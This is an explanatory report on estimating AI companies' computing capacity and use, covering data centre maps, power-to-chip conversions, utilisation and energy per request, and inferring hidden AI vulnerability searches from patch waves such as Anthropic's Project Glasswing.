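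Epoch AI has to find the type of chip by other means. If it knows nothing about a site's hardware, it looks at which chips the owner was buying and assumes they went into service one quarter after their sale. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips for the whole Omaha site. The images are good evidence for the power figure, but the chip figure also depends on estimates of Google's chip fleet and would be wrong if Google had put its newest chips elsewhere.

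### The share that the map covers

When Epoch AI launched its map in November 2025, press accounts disagreed about what its 15% figure meant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* states that the 13 sites then on the map held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, or 2.5 million H100e out of roughly 15 million. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted the figure correctly. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, reversed it by writing that a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities accounted for roughly 15%.

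The mistake is easy to make and changes the answer a lot. If the map had missed only 15%, the world total would have been 2.5 million ÷ 0.85, or 2.9 million H100e, about a fifth of Epoch AI's figure.

The map has since grown to 99 sites with a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in service worldwide on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. If the missing sites do as much computing per watt as the mapped ones, AI data centres have about 34 gigawatts of IT power worldwide, with a range of 20 to 52 from the uncertainty in coverage alone. To narrow this range much, Epoch AI would have to find more of the missing sites, many of which are under 100 megawatts, or improve its figures for chip sales, which it uses to estimate the world total. Better measurements of the mapped sites would make little difference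 to the range.

Even a complete map would not show how much computing each AI company has. Cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret, so the user of a site may be unknown even when its power is well known. A company's own statement is usually a better starting point for estimating its computing.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI has reported computing capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a calculation that converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range of values, sampled from these ranges many times and reported the median result with a 90% interval.

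| Step | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated power | 1,900 MW | Fixed | OpenAI's statement |
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW | Figures given to 0.1 GW |
| IT power or whole-site power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 | Judgement |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 | Judgement |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW | Calculated |
| Delay between sale and use of chips | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters | Judgement from a few examples |
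| IT power ÷ server power | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 | Expert advice and a reference design |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Calculated |

Rounding hardly matters. A figure of 1.9 could stand for anything from 1.85 to 1.95, which is less than 3% either way.

A more serious question is whether the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant the power of whole sites, which would require dividing the figure by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. Its reasons include that the industry more often quotes IT power, and that the alternative would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seems surprisingly low. The second reason is some evidence, but it uses an expectation about the answer to choose an input. If that expectation came from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, the estimate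 of 1.64 million H100e based on the same spending is not a fully independent check.

The next adjustment allows for errors in OpenAI's own total. Epoch AI weights it slightly upwards but gives no evidence for doing so. Together with the previous adjustments, it brings the estimate of IT power to about 1,950 megawatts.

Converting megawatts into numbers of chips requires knowing the mix of chips in use. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips in 2025, and it reportedly rents them on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that older chips stayed in use and that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales that year, excluding models made for China. It divides the new capacity among chip models according to the total power that the chips sold of each model would need. If Nvidia had sold a million chips needing 1,500 watts each and a million needing 1,000 watts each,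 100 megawatts of new capacity would include 60 megawatts of the first model and 40 of the second.

The delay matters because Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, alongside the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. If the delay was one quarter, the chips that OpenAI switched on during 2025 were sold between October 2024 and September 2025. If it was two quarters, they were sold between July 2024 and June 2025, a period with fewer Blackwell sales.

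An H100 needs 1,275 watts of server power, including its share of the server's processors, memory and networking. Other computing equipment in the building multiplies this by 1.14, to 1,453 watts. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system needs 2,090 watts on the same basis, but it counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports 688 H100e if all the chips are H100s and 1,211 if they are all GB200 chips.

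A simplified version of the last step comes close to the published result. Epoch AI's model implies about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. One Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers together need about 4,240 watts and count as 4.01 H100e. Dividing 1,950 megawatts by 4,240 watts gives 460,000 of these groups, or 1.14 million physical chips worth 1.84 million H100e. The full model gives 1.74 million H100e, probably in large part because it also includes some A100s, an older chip that does less computing per watt.

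### Which inputs matter most

The 1.9 gigawatt figure comes from a company's statement, and no step in the calculation uses a meter reading. The server wattages and chip speeds come from manufacturers' specifications, and the sales mix comes mainly from chip companies' reported revenue. The other inputs are judgements, some better informed than others. The next table shows how far the estimate would move if one input varied across its 90% interval and the others stayed at their medians. The delay row uses Epoch AI's own figure for the delay's effect, a factor of 0.83 to 1.16, and the other rows are calculated by simple proportion.

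| Input that varies | Estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| Rounding | 1.71 to 1.77 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's figure | 1.51 to 2.01 |
| IT power ÷ server power | 1.47 to 1.98 |
| Delay between sale and use | 1.44 to 2.02 |
| IT power or whole-site power | 1.28 to 1.85 |

Three of the judgements can each move the estimate by about 15% in either direction, and settling one would leave the other two open. By contrast, OpenAI could say in one sentence whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. If the figure covers whole sites with a PUE of 1.4, the estimate falls to about 1.25 million. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% probability, which keeps it near the bottom of the interval. If the two readings were equally likely, the median would be about 1.5 million.

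The range for the delay probably understates the uncertainty about the chip mix. CoreWeave disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025, but Epoch AI acknowledges the lack of detailed evidence on delays. Epoch AI also applies the same delay to every chip. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 systems for months after delivery. If OpenAI's suppliers had this problem, OpenAI's fleet contained fewer Blackwells than Epoch AI assumes. But OpenAI is one of the largest users of Nvidia chips and may have received new ones ahead of other customers.

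The extreme cases limit how much this could matter. OpenAI added 1.3 of its 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. The total would be 1.99 million H100e if all the new capacity had been GB200s and all the old had been H100s, and 1.31 million if every chip had been an H100. These limits ignore the A100s and the uncertainty about power, but they do not depend on Nvidia's sales mix or on any assumed delay.

The estimate also depends on which computing counts as OpenAI's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts probably exclude this. Including it could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's capacity, which would raise the estimate from 1.74 million to nearly 2.2 million. Leaving it out makes sense when comparing companies' research resources, because OpenAI may not be able to use it for research, but would be an error when estimating all the computing that runs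 OpenAI's models. Both figures estimate how many chips were available, not how busy they were.

The conversion factor changed even within a single year. OpenAI's stated power rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI's power-based estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e, a factor of 4.5, mainly because the new chips do more computing per watt. An analyst who assumed a fixed number of H100e per gigawatt would have underestimated OpenAI's growth by almost a third.

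## From chips and electricity to work done

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 describes what those chips could do. To estimate what a fleet actually did, an analyst needs one more multiplication:

operations = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and one H100e can perform 1,979 trillion of them a second in 8-bit arithmetic. In full use, 1.74 million H100e would perform about 1.1 × 10^29 operations a year. Utilisation is the share of this rated capacity that does useful work. At 10% utilisation the total is 1.1 × 10^28, and at 40% it is 4.3 × 10^28.

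This calculation keeps the fleet at its end-of-2025 size for a whole year, but OpenAI began 2025 with only about 384,000 H100e. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged 0.9 million H100e during the year, and the totals for 2025 would be about half as large.

### Measured utilisation

Engineers usually measure utilisation in training by counting only the operations that the model's design requires, leaving out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports average utilisation of 25.1% across 608 training jobs that a research group ran at a commercial cluster in August and September 2025, each using between 8 and 5,888 H100s. A separate estimate, based on counters inside the chips, averaged 25.0%. The two methods differed by 6 percentage points on a typical job, so the average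 is more trustworthy than the figure for any single job.

Newer chips don't necessarily do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% when training was running smoothly on Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. Slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18%.

Both sources measure utilisation against the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. For an H100 this is 989 trillion operations a second, half the 8-bit rating that defines an H100e. A utilisation of 25.1% on the 16-bit scale is therefore 12.5% of the 8-bit rating, and an analyst who overlooked the difference would get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

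Some companies do much worse than these averages. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites a person who saw an internal memo that put xAI's utilisation at around 11% across about 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival company called this "appallingly low" but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%. The article doesn't give the peak speed used to calculate either percentage. The table assumes 16-bit peak speeds unless otherwise noted.

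| Utilisation of 1.74 million H100e | Share of 8-bit rating | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the 8-bit peak | 40% | 4.3 × 10^28 |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 20% | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 25.1% of the 16-bit peak | 12.5% | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 11% of the 16-bit peak | 5.5% | 0.6 × 10^28 |

To reach the top row, a company would have to do nearly all its work in 8-bit arithmetic, at an efficiency that most developers apparently struggle to reach. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers the models of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and treats only one of them as trained in 8-bit. Training is therefore more likely to fall in the lower half of the 10–40% range, and could fall below 10%.

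These measurements also leave out the time chips sit idle between jobs. The Information describes training as "bursty", because researchers stop to study the results before deciding what to run next. If chips average 12.5% of their rating during jobs and are running jobs 80% of the time, utilisation over the whole period is 10%.

Comparable measurements for serving users are scarce. Utilisation is probably lower than in training, because a chip generating text often has to wait for data from memory. Each time it produces a token, it must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Suppose the chip could do 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one parameter, but needs only 2 operations per parameter for each user. Utilisation would be 0.3% with one user and 20% with 60 users served together, because the chip could use each fetched parameter for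 all 60. Operators do group requests like this, but outsiders rarely know how large the groups are.

An operator's own dashboard can also mislead. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip can register as busy while it waits for data and does little arithmetic. A company that reports 90% "GPU utilisation" may mean only that its chips registered as busy 90% of the time.

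### Chips without power or customers

Estimates based on purchases can include chips that nobody has switched on, such as the stored Amazon racks that Business Insider reported in October 2026. Under its Early Rack Receipt programme, Amazon takes ownership of racks earlier in the supply chain, according to Singh. The racks are bought earlier but not connected to power any earlier, so an analyst who used delivery times from previous years would assume that they started work sooner than they did.

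Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, with a 90% interval of 55 to 88%, and 74% of Meta's. It used the same range of delays between sale and use as in its OpenAI estimate. Google's percentage implies about 3.4 million working H100e out of 5.0 million owned. Both percentages come from a model, and nobody outside the companies has counted the working chips.

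The gap is large mainly because the fleets are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own fleet grew by a factor of about 3.7 during 2025. At a steady growth rate, the fleet three months earlier would be 72% of the current one, so a three-month delay would leave about 28% of the chips waiting. A shortage of power would lengthen the delay. Singh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centre developers in the United States will be 32 gigawatts short of the power they need through 2028, a shortfall of 34%.

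The OpenAI estimate is less prone to this error because it starts from the power capacity that OpenAI says it uses. It would still include chips that are powered but underused. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Colossus 1, xAI's first large cluster in Memphis, may have had more capacity than users of the company's Grok chatbot needed. xAI then handed the cluster's capacity, over 220,000 chips, to its rival Anthropic. If the reports are right, the same chips and buildings could have gone from light to heavy use without any change visible in satellite images.

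### Training, experiments and customers

The total number of operations a fleet performs also doesn't show what they were for. An AI company divides its computing among serving customers, the final training runs for its released models, and other research, including failed experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Outside estimates of this division start with spending, because companies have disclosed or leaked more about it than about their computing operations.

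| Company and period | Estimated division of computing spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion on research and development, of which 9.6% went on final training runs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion on research and development, half of the total |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion on research and development, $2.7 billion on serving customers |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million on research and development, of which 22.6% went on final training runs |
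| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million on research and development, of which 12.3% went on final training runs |

The figures for the two Chinese companies have the best documentation. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how many operations each final run took. They converted operations into money with this formula:

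cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10^25 operations on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, would take about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and cost $22 million at $2 an hour. The same run would cost $37 million at 15% utilisation and $16 million at 35%. Denain and Wu sampled utilisation and prices from ranges like these 50,000 times. Their utilisation range for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, is 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make those runs more expensive and raise the share of spending on final training.

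Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research budget spent on final training falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, although the lower figure is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind those models. In all three companies, however, final training takes up a minority of the research budget. An outsider who divided OpenAI's 2024 research budget by the average cost of its released models would get about ten times as many models as it released.

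The Anthropic split is weaker evidence. Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion training cost from press reports and inferred the cost of serving customers from the company's profit margin. Anthropic reportedly expected $4.5 billion of revenue and a 40% gross margin, which leaves 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, for serving customers. Some of that may have paid for things other than computing, such as customer support. The split may also be out of date, because Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

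The split between research and other uses can change quickly. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If these totals are comparable with the research figures, research's share of the spending fell from nearly three-quarters to half within a year.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of operations. Denain and Wu warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. The next table splits OpenAI's 2025 budget, assuming that final runs still took a tenth of research spending, then applies illustrative utilisation rates.

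| Use | Share of spending | Utilisation (illustrative) | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| Final training runs | 5% | 30% | 11% |
| Other research | 45% | 15% | 51% |

On these assumptions, final training accounts for 5% of the spending but 11% of the operations. The two shares would be equal if utilisation were the same for all three uses. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to the truth.

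The categories are becoming harder to separate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. An analyst who counted this work as serving customers would miss the growth, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want companies to report internal use separately.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has 46% of the company's working AI chips, with a 90% interval of 32 to 67%. It assumed that DeepMind's models use 35% of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half, and it says the result involves "significant guesswork". Companies can also share a site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data centre in Memphis with 946 megawatts of IT power, where Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all use the chips.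 The site's power draw would not show how the companies divide the chips.

### From operations to tokens and agents

Even if the number of operations were known, the amount of text would be uncertain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the standard approximation that training on one token takes six operations for every parameter the model uses on that token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If OpenAI's fleet did nothing but run a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 1.1 to 4.3 × 10^28 operations could generate 54 to 217 quadrillion tokens. A model that uses a tenth as many parameters per token could generate ten times as many tokens with the same operations. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its leading models, so this uncertainty adds to the uncertainty about utilisation.

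Memory often limits how many agents can run at once, because each one needs room for the long history of its task. *The finances of AI* summarises an Epoch AI estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The range for frontier models alone spans a factor of five, and the estimate does not cover how many agents there will be work for.

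The amount of agent work that each unit of computing can support also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. An analyst who assumed a fixed ratio would have underestimated the growth in potential agent work by more than 40%.

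### Energy per request

An analyst can estimate the number of requests without counting chips or operations by dividing electricity use by the energy per request. In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). One terawatt-hour (a trillion Wh) would therefore be enough for about 4.2 trillion such prompts.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest, since people use AI for much longer tasks and the energy per prompt changes fast. Google also reported that its median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or about 8 Wh. Anyone who applied the old figure to the new electricity use would have underestimated the number of prompts by a factor of 33.

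The most recent collection of estimates, *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), is a database of 134 published values. They differ partly because their sources count different things. For example, Google's 0.24 Wh includes cooling and idle machines, whereas the company's figure for the active AI chips alone was 0.10 Wh. Bahi adjusts the estimates to cover the whole server and the building's overheads, then takes a typical value for each kind of task.

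| Request | Energy per request (Wh) | Requests per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Google's median text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 | 4.2 trillion |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 2.9 trillion (1.0–6.3 trillion) |
| Answer with hidden reasoning | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 213 billion (29–909 billion) |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 6.7 billion (3.4–16.7 billion) |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | 465 million (169–833 million) |

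A terawatt-hour can power roughly 600 times as many of Google's median prompts as agent tasks. The energy estimates for short chats are fairly solid, because five independent estimates for typical commercial systems fall within a factor of 1.8 of each other. The figure for agent tasks comes from a single source, and Bahi ranks the agent figures as the least certain in the database. Those figures come from two individuals who multiplied the token counts in their logs by assumed amounts of energy per token. No provider has published energy measurements for its most advanced agents.

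The main unknown is the energy needed to re-read text that the provider has already processed and cached. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, in which the median request from an agent had 68,000 tokens of context and produced only 247 new ones. About 63,000 of the context tokens came from the cache. Simon Couch, one of the two individuals in Bahi's database, assumes 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 for new input and 39 for cached input. With these factors, the request would need:

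- 0.5 Wh for the output
- 2.0 Wh for the new input
- 2.5 Wh for the cached input

The total is 4.9 Wh, and about 30 such requests would add up to the 150 Wh in the table. But the other analyst, Zeke Hausfather, considers a range of 1 to 25% for the energy a cached token needs compared with a new one. Over that range, the same request would need 2.7 to 8.6 Wh.

Agents on small models can use far less energy. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a failed attempt at a standard bug-fixing task, which could involve 50 to 60 calls to the model, used about 3 Wh on a consumer device. That is a fiftieth of Bahi's figure, though the model is small enough to run on a laptop and successful attempts may differ. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared direct questions to a model with systems of one, two and four agents, and found that energy use generally rose with complexity. *How Do AI Agents Spend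 Your Money?* (2026) tested eight leading models on software tasks and found that these tasks took orders of magnitude more tokens than chat. The models were poor at predicting how many tokens a task would need.

Because requests vary so much in energy use, an estimate of their number should divide total energy by the mean energy per request, not the median. Suppose 99 of every 100 requests are ordinary prompts at 0.24 Wh and one is an agent task at 150 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.74 Wh. A terawatt-hour is then enough for 575 billion requests, about a seventh of the result from dividing by the median.

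The division can still rule out some explanations. OpenAI's stated capacity implies electricity use of 10 to 13.3 TWh a year. If half of that served customers, in line with its spending, it would be enough for at least 40 billion short chat answers a day. Even with OpenAI's later figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, each user would have to receive more than 30 answers a day to use it all. ChatGPT handled about a billion messages a day in December 2024, so short chats almost certainly took only a small part of this electricity. The rest could have gone to longer answers, agents, images or idle machines, but we can't tell which from the total.

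### The internet's electricity use in 1999

A wrong conversion factor can be very misleading, as it was in a 1999 argument over how much electricity computers use. That May, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of US electricity, and computers as a whole about 13%. They predicted that the digital economy could soon need half of the country's supply. They assumed, among other things, that a typical PC and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts.

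Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied in December. They checked the estimate for each type of equipment, replacing assumed wattages with measured ones where they could, and found that the total for the internet was about eight times too high, which put its share at around 1%. Huber and Mills had multiplied the number of devices by watts per device, so every overestimated wattage inflated the total. Metering a few PCs exposed this mistake, which a more accurate count of PCs would not have done.

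Estimates for AI agents are open to the same error, because they multiply a few uncertain values by very large numbers of people. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each requested twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, the requests would draw 63 gigawatts on average, about as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this figure as an illustration of scale rather than a forecast. If an agent task needed 3 Wh instead of 150, the total would be 1.5 gigawatts. Metering a few hundred ordinary agent tasks would improve the estimate more than better data on the number of users.

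### What a power reading leaves open

A meter shows how much energy a data centre uses, but the energy per operation depends on the chips, the precision of the arithmetic and how much data is moved. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* predicts that power will rise in step with useful operations only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. When memory access is the bottleneck, chips can do much less arithmetic without a matching drop in power.

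The same electricity can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation, even when the operator is hiding nothing. Suppose the computing equipment at a site uses 1 TWh and always draws its rated power. H100s running at 12.5% of their 8-bit rating would perform about 0.6 × 10^27 operations, while chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 system running at 40% would perform 3.4 × 10^27, more than five times as many. Utilisation accounts for a factor of 3.2 in that gap, so knowing the type of chip would remove less than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

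An inspector checking a company's declared computing faces a harder version of this problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates that the undeclared computing a power reading cannot rule out ranges from 0.059 to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity, depending on what else the inspector can check.

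## From waves of patches to hidden searches for flaws

Some dark compute is used to search software for security flaws. These searches run on private machines, and whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it secret at first so that attackers can't use it. But the software's maintainer may later release a patch, a change to the code that fixes the flaw, which leaves a public trace of the search. A surge of security updates across many products in a short time is called a patch wave, and an analyst who sees one can try to estimate how much AI searching came before it.

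To estimate hidden AI searches for flaws from a wave of patches, an analyst needs to know how many of the patches exist because of AI, how many flaws the AI found for each one that somebody fixed, and how much computing it used to find each flaw.

### From a private find to a public patch

Most finders follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately to the maintainer and publish it only after a fix or a deadline. The usual deadline is 90 days, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If a patch comes out sooner, the finder typically waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so users have time to install the patch.

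Suppose an AI system finds a flaw on 1 March, and people confirm it and report it to the maintainer by 10 April. If the maintainer releases a fix on 24 April, outsiders can see the changed code that day, but the finder does not publish the details until 8 June. If no fix appears, the finder publishes them on 9 July. Either way, more than three months pass before outsiders can connect the flaw with the search that found it.

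Real delays are less regular. By June 2026, ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline, as Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. In November, Anthropic still had overdue, unpublished reports of serious flaws and gave maintainers of the affected software 30 more days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

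The phrase "patch wave" became common after a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026) dates the warning to 1 May 2026. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for "a rush of software updates", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He argued that skilled people using AI could exploit decades of neglected software faults. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" across open-source, commercial and online software.

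The warning was a forecast, and the press accounts give no size or date for the wave. Later patch counts can therefore support the prediction that patches would increase, but little else. The warning also came after the largest early surge, in Mozilla's Firefox browser, had begun.

### How a patch gave Meltdown away

Outsiders have inferred a secret flaw from a patch before. In late 2017, Linux developers began rushing a change called page-table isolation into the kernel, the core of the operating system. It separated the kernel's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs, but it noticeably slowed some workloads. Developers would normally debate a change that hurt performance this much for a long time and keep it out of versions already in use. The reasons they gave in public seemed too weak to explain the hurry.

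Then an engineer at the chip maker AMD wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the protection, and briefly explained why. Observers correctly concluded that Intel's processors had a serious undisclosed flaw that could expose protected memory. Researchers disclosed the flaw, Meltdown, on 3 January 2018, several days earlier than planned.

The observers succeeded because the Meltdown patch was hurried and specific, and it slowed computers down. Most security fixes are small and look routine, so they reveal less. Even the Meltdown patch didn't reveal how much work went into finding the flaw. Several teams had found it independently, and the patch would have looked the same if only one had.

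### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

The most detailed public record of an AI search for flaws comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a dashboard with a count for each stage of that open-source work (Anthropic, 2026).

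| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Distinct crashes and suspected flaws, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm has checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firm judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 1,862 after review by a firm and 3,225 directly |
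| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainer has released a fix |

The first big drop comes from a shortage of people to check the candidates. Firms have reviewed only about one in six. Anthropic sends some of the unreviewed candidates to maintainers, often because the maintainers ask for everything at once. These reports may include false alarms.

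Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry contains little more than a date and a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute it to check that they haven't changed since the entry was made. This check doesn't show that the flaw is real. The ledger has 7,349 entries, so four-fifths of the candidates have no hash to check.

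The dashboard and the ledger give different numbers of fixes. On 22 May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, according to figures an Oracle engineer preserved on a public mailing list (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The ledger listed 27 fixes. In September, Garrity counted 202 fixes in the ledger, while the dashboard listed 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

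By November the gap had widened, with 217 fixes in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the ledger's figure and called 217 fixes for 37,966 findings "a staggering failure". It also noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same two months.

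Much of the gap probably comes from labels that are updated late. VulnCheck found 4,866 ledger entries marked as reported and 217 marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The total of 5,083 nearly matches the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the two records seem to cover the same reports, which would mean that about 412 patched flaws are still marked as reported in the ledger. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when the disclosure window closes, which could explain the delay. VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for the patches that the ledger doesn't yet identify.

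Poireault asked Anthropic for comment and had received no answer when the article appeared on 11 November. According to a note in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals, including the number of reports, fell between October and November because Anthropic had found that many of its reports duplicated each other.

Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as the same bug as another Anthropic finding, which contradicts VulnCheck's interpretation of the duplicates as flaws that other people had found while Anthropic's reports waited. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger. If the same were true of all 37,966 candidates, about 29,400 would remain after removing duplicates.

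### Reading the wave backwards

An analyst who saw only the patches would need to know how many candidates lay behind each one. Anthropic's figures give several answers.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Patched (dashboard) | Candidates per patch | Fixed (ledger) | Candidates per ledger fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 237 | 27 | 853 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 62 | 202 | 129 |
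| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 60 | 217 | 175 |

Even on the dashboard's figures, the ratio of candidates to patches fell by a factor of about four in less than six months. In May, there were 14.4 candidates for every report and 16.5 reports for every patch. By November, these ratios had fallen to 7.5 and 8.1. Anthropic was reporting a larger share of its candidates, and maintainers had had more time to fix the flaws reported early on. An analyst who multiplied November's 629 patches by May's ratio of candidates to patches would estimate 149,000 candidates, nearly four times the true number.

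In Firefox, the ratio of flaws to patches was close to one. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview. It was searching its own code, so it didn't have to wait for another organisation to act on its reports. Because the 271 are flaws that Mozilla accepted, they should be compared with the confirmed flaws in Anthropic's open-source work, which still numbered almost ten for each patch.

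Firefox received 15 to 30 security fixes a month during 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to Mozilla figures reported by the security company Heimdal. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the April fixes. An analyst who subtracted the 2025 level from April's total and credited the rest to Mythos Preview would get 393 to 408, about 50% too high. The other 152 fixes in April were also far above the usual monthly number. Many of them may be due to other AI models, which Mozilla had been using since early 2026.

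The Glasswing partners fall between these cases. They verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning added about 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 patches so far. That is about 14 flaws per patch, although one patch can fix several.

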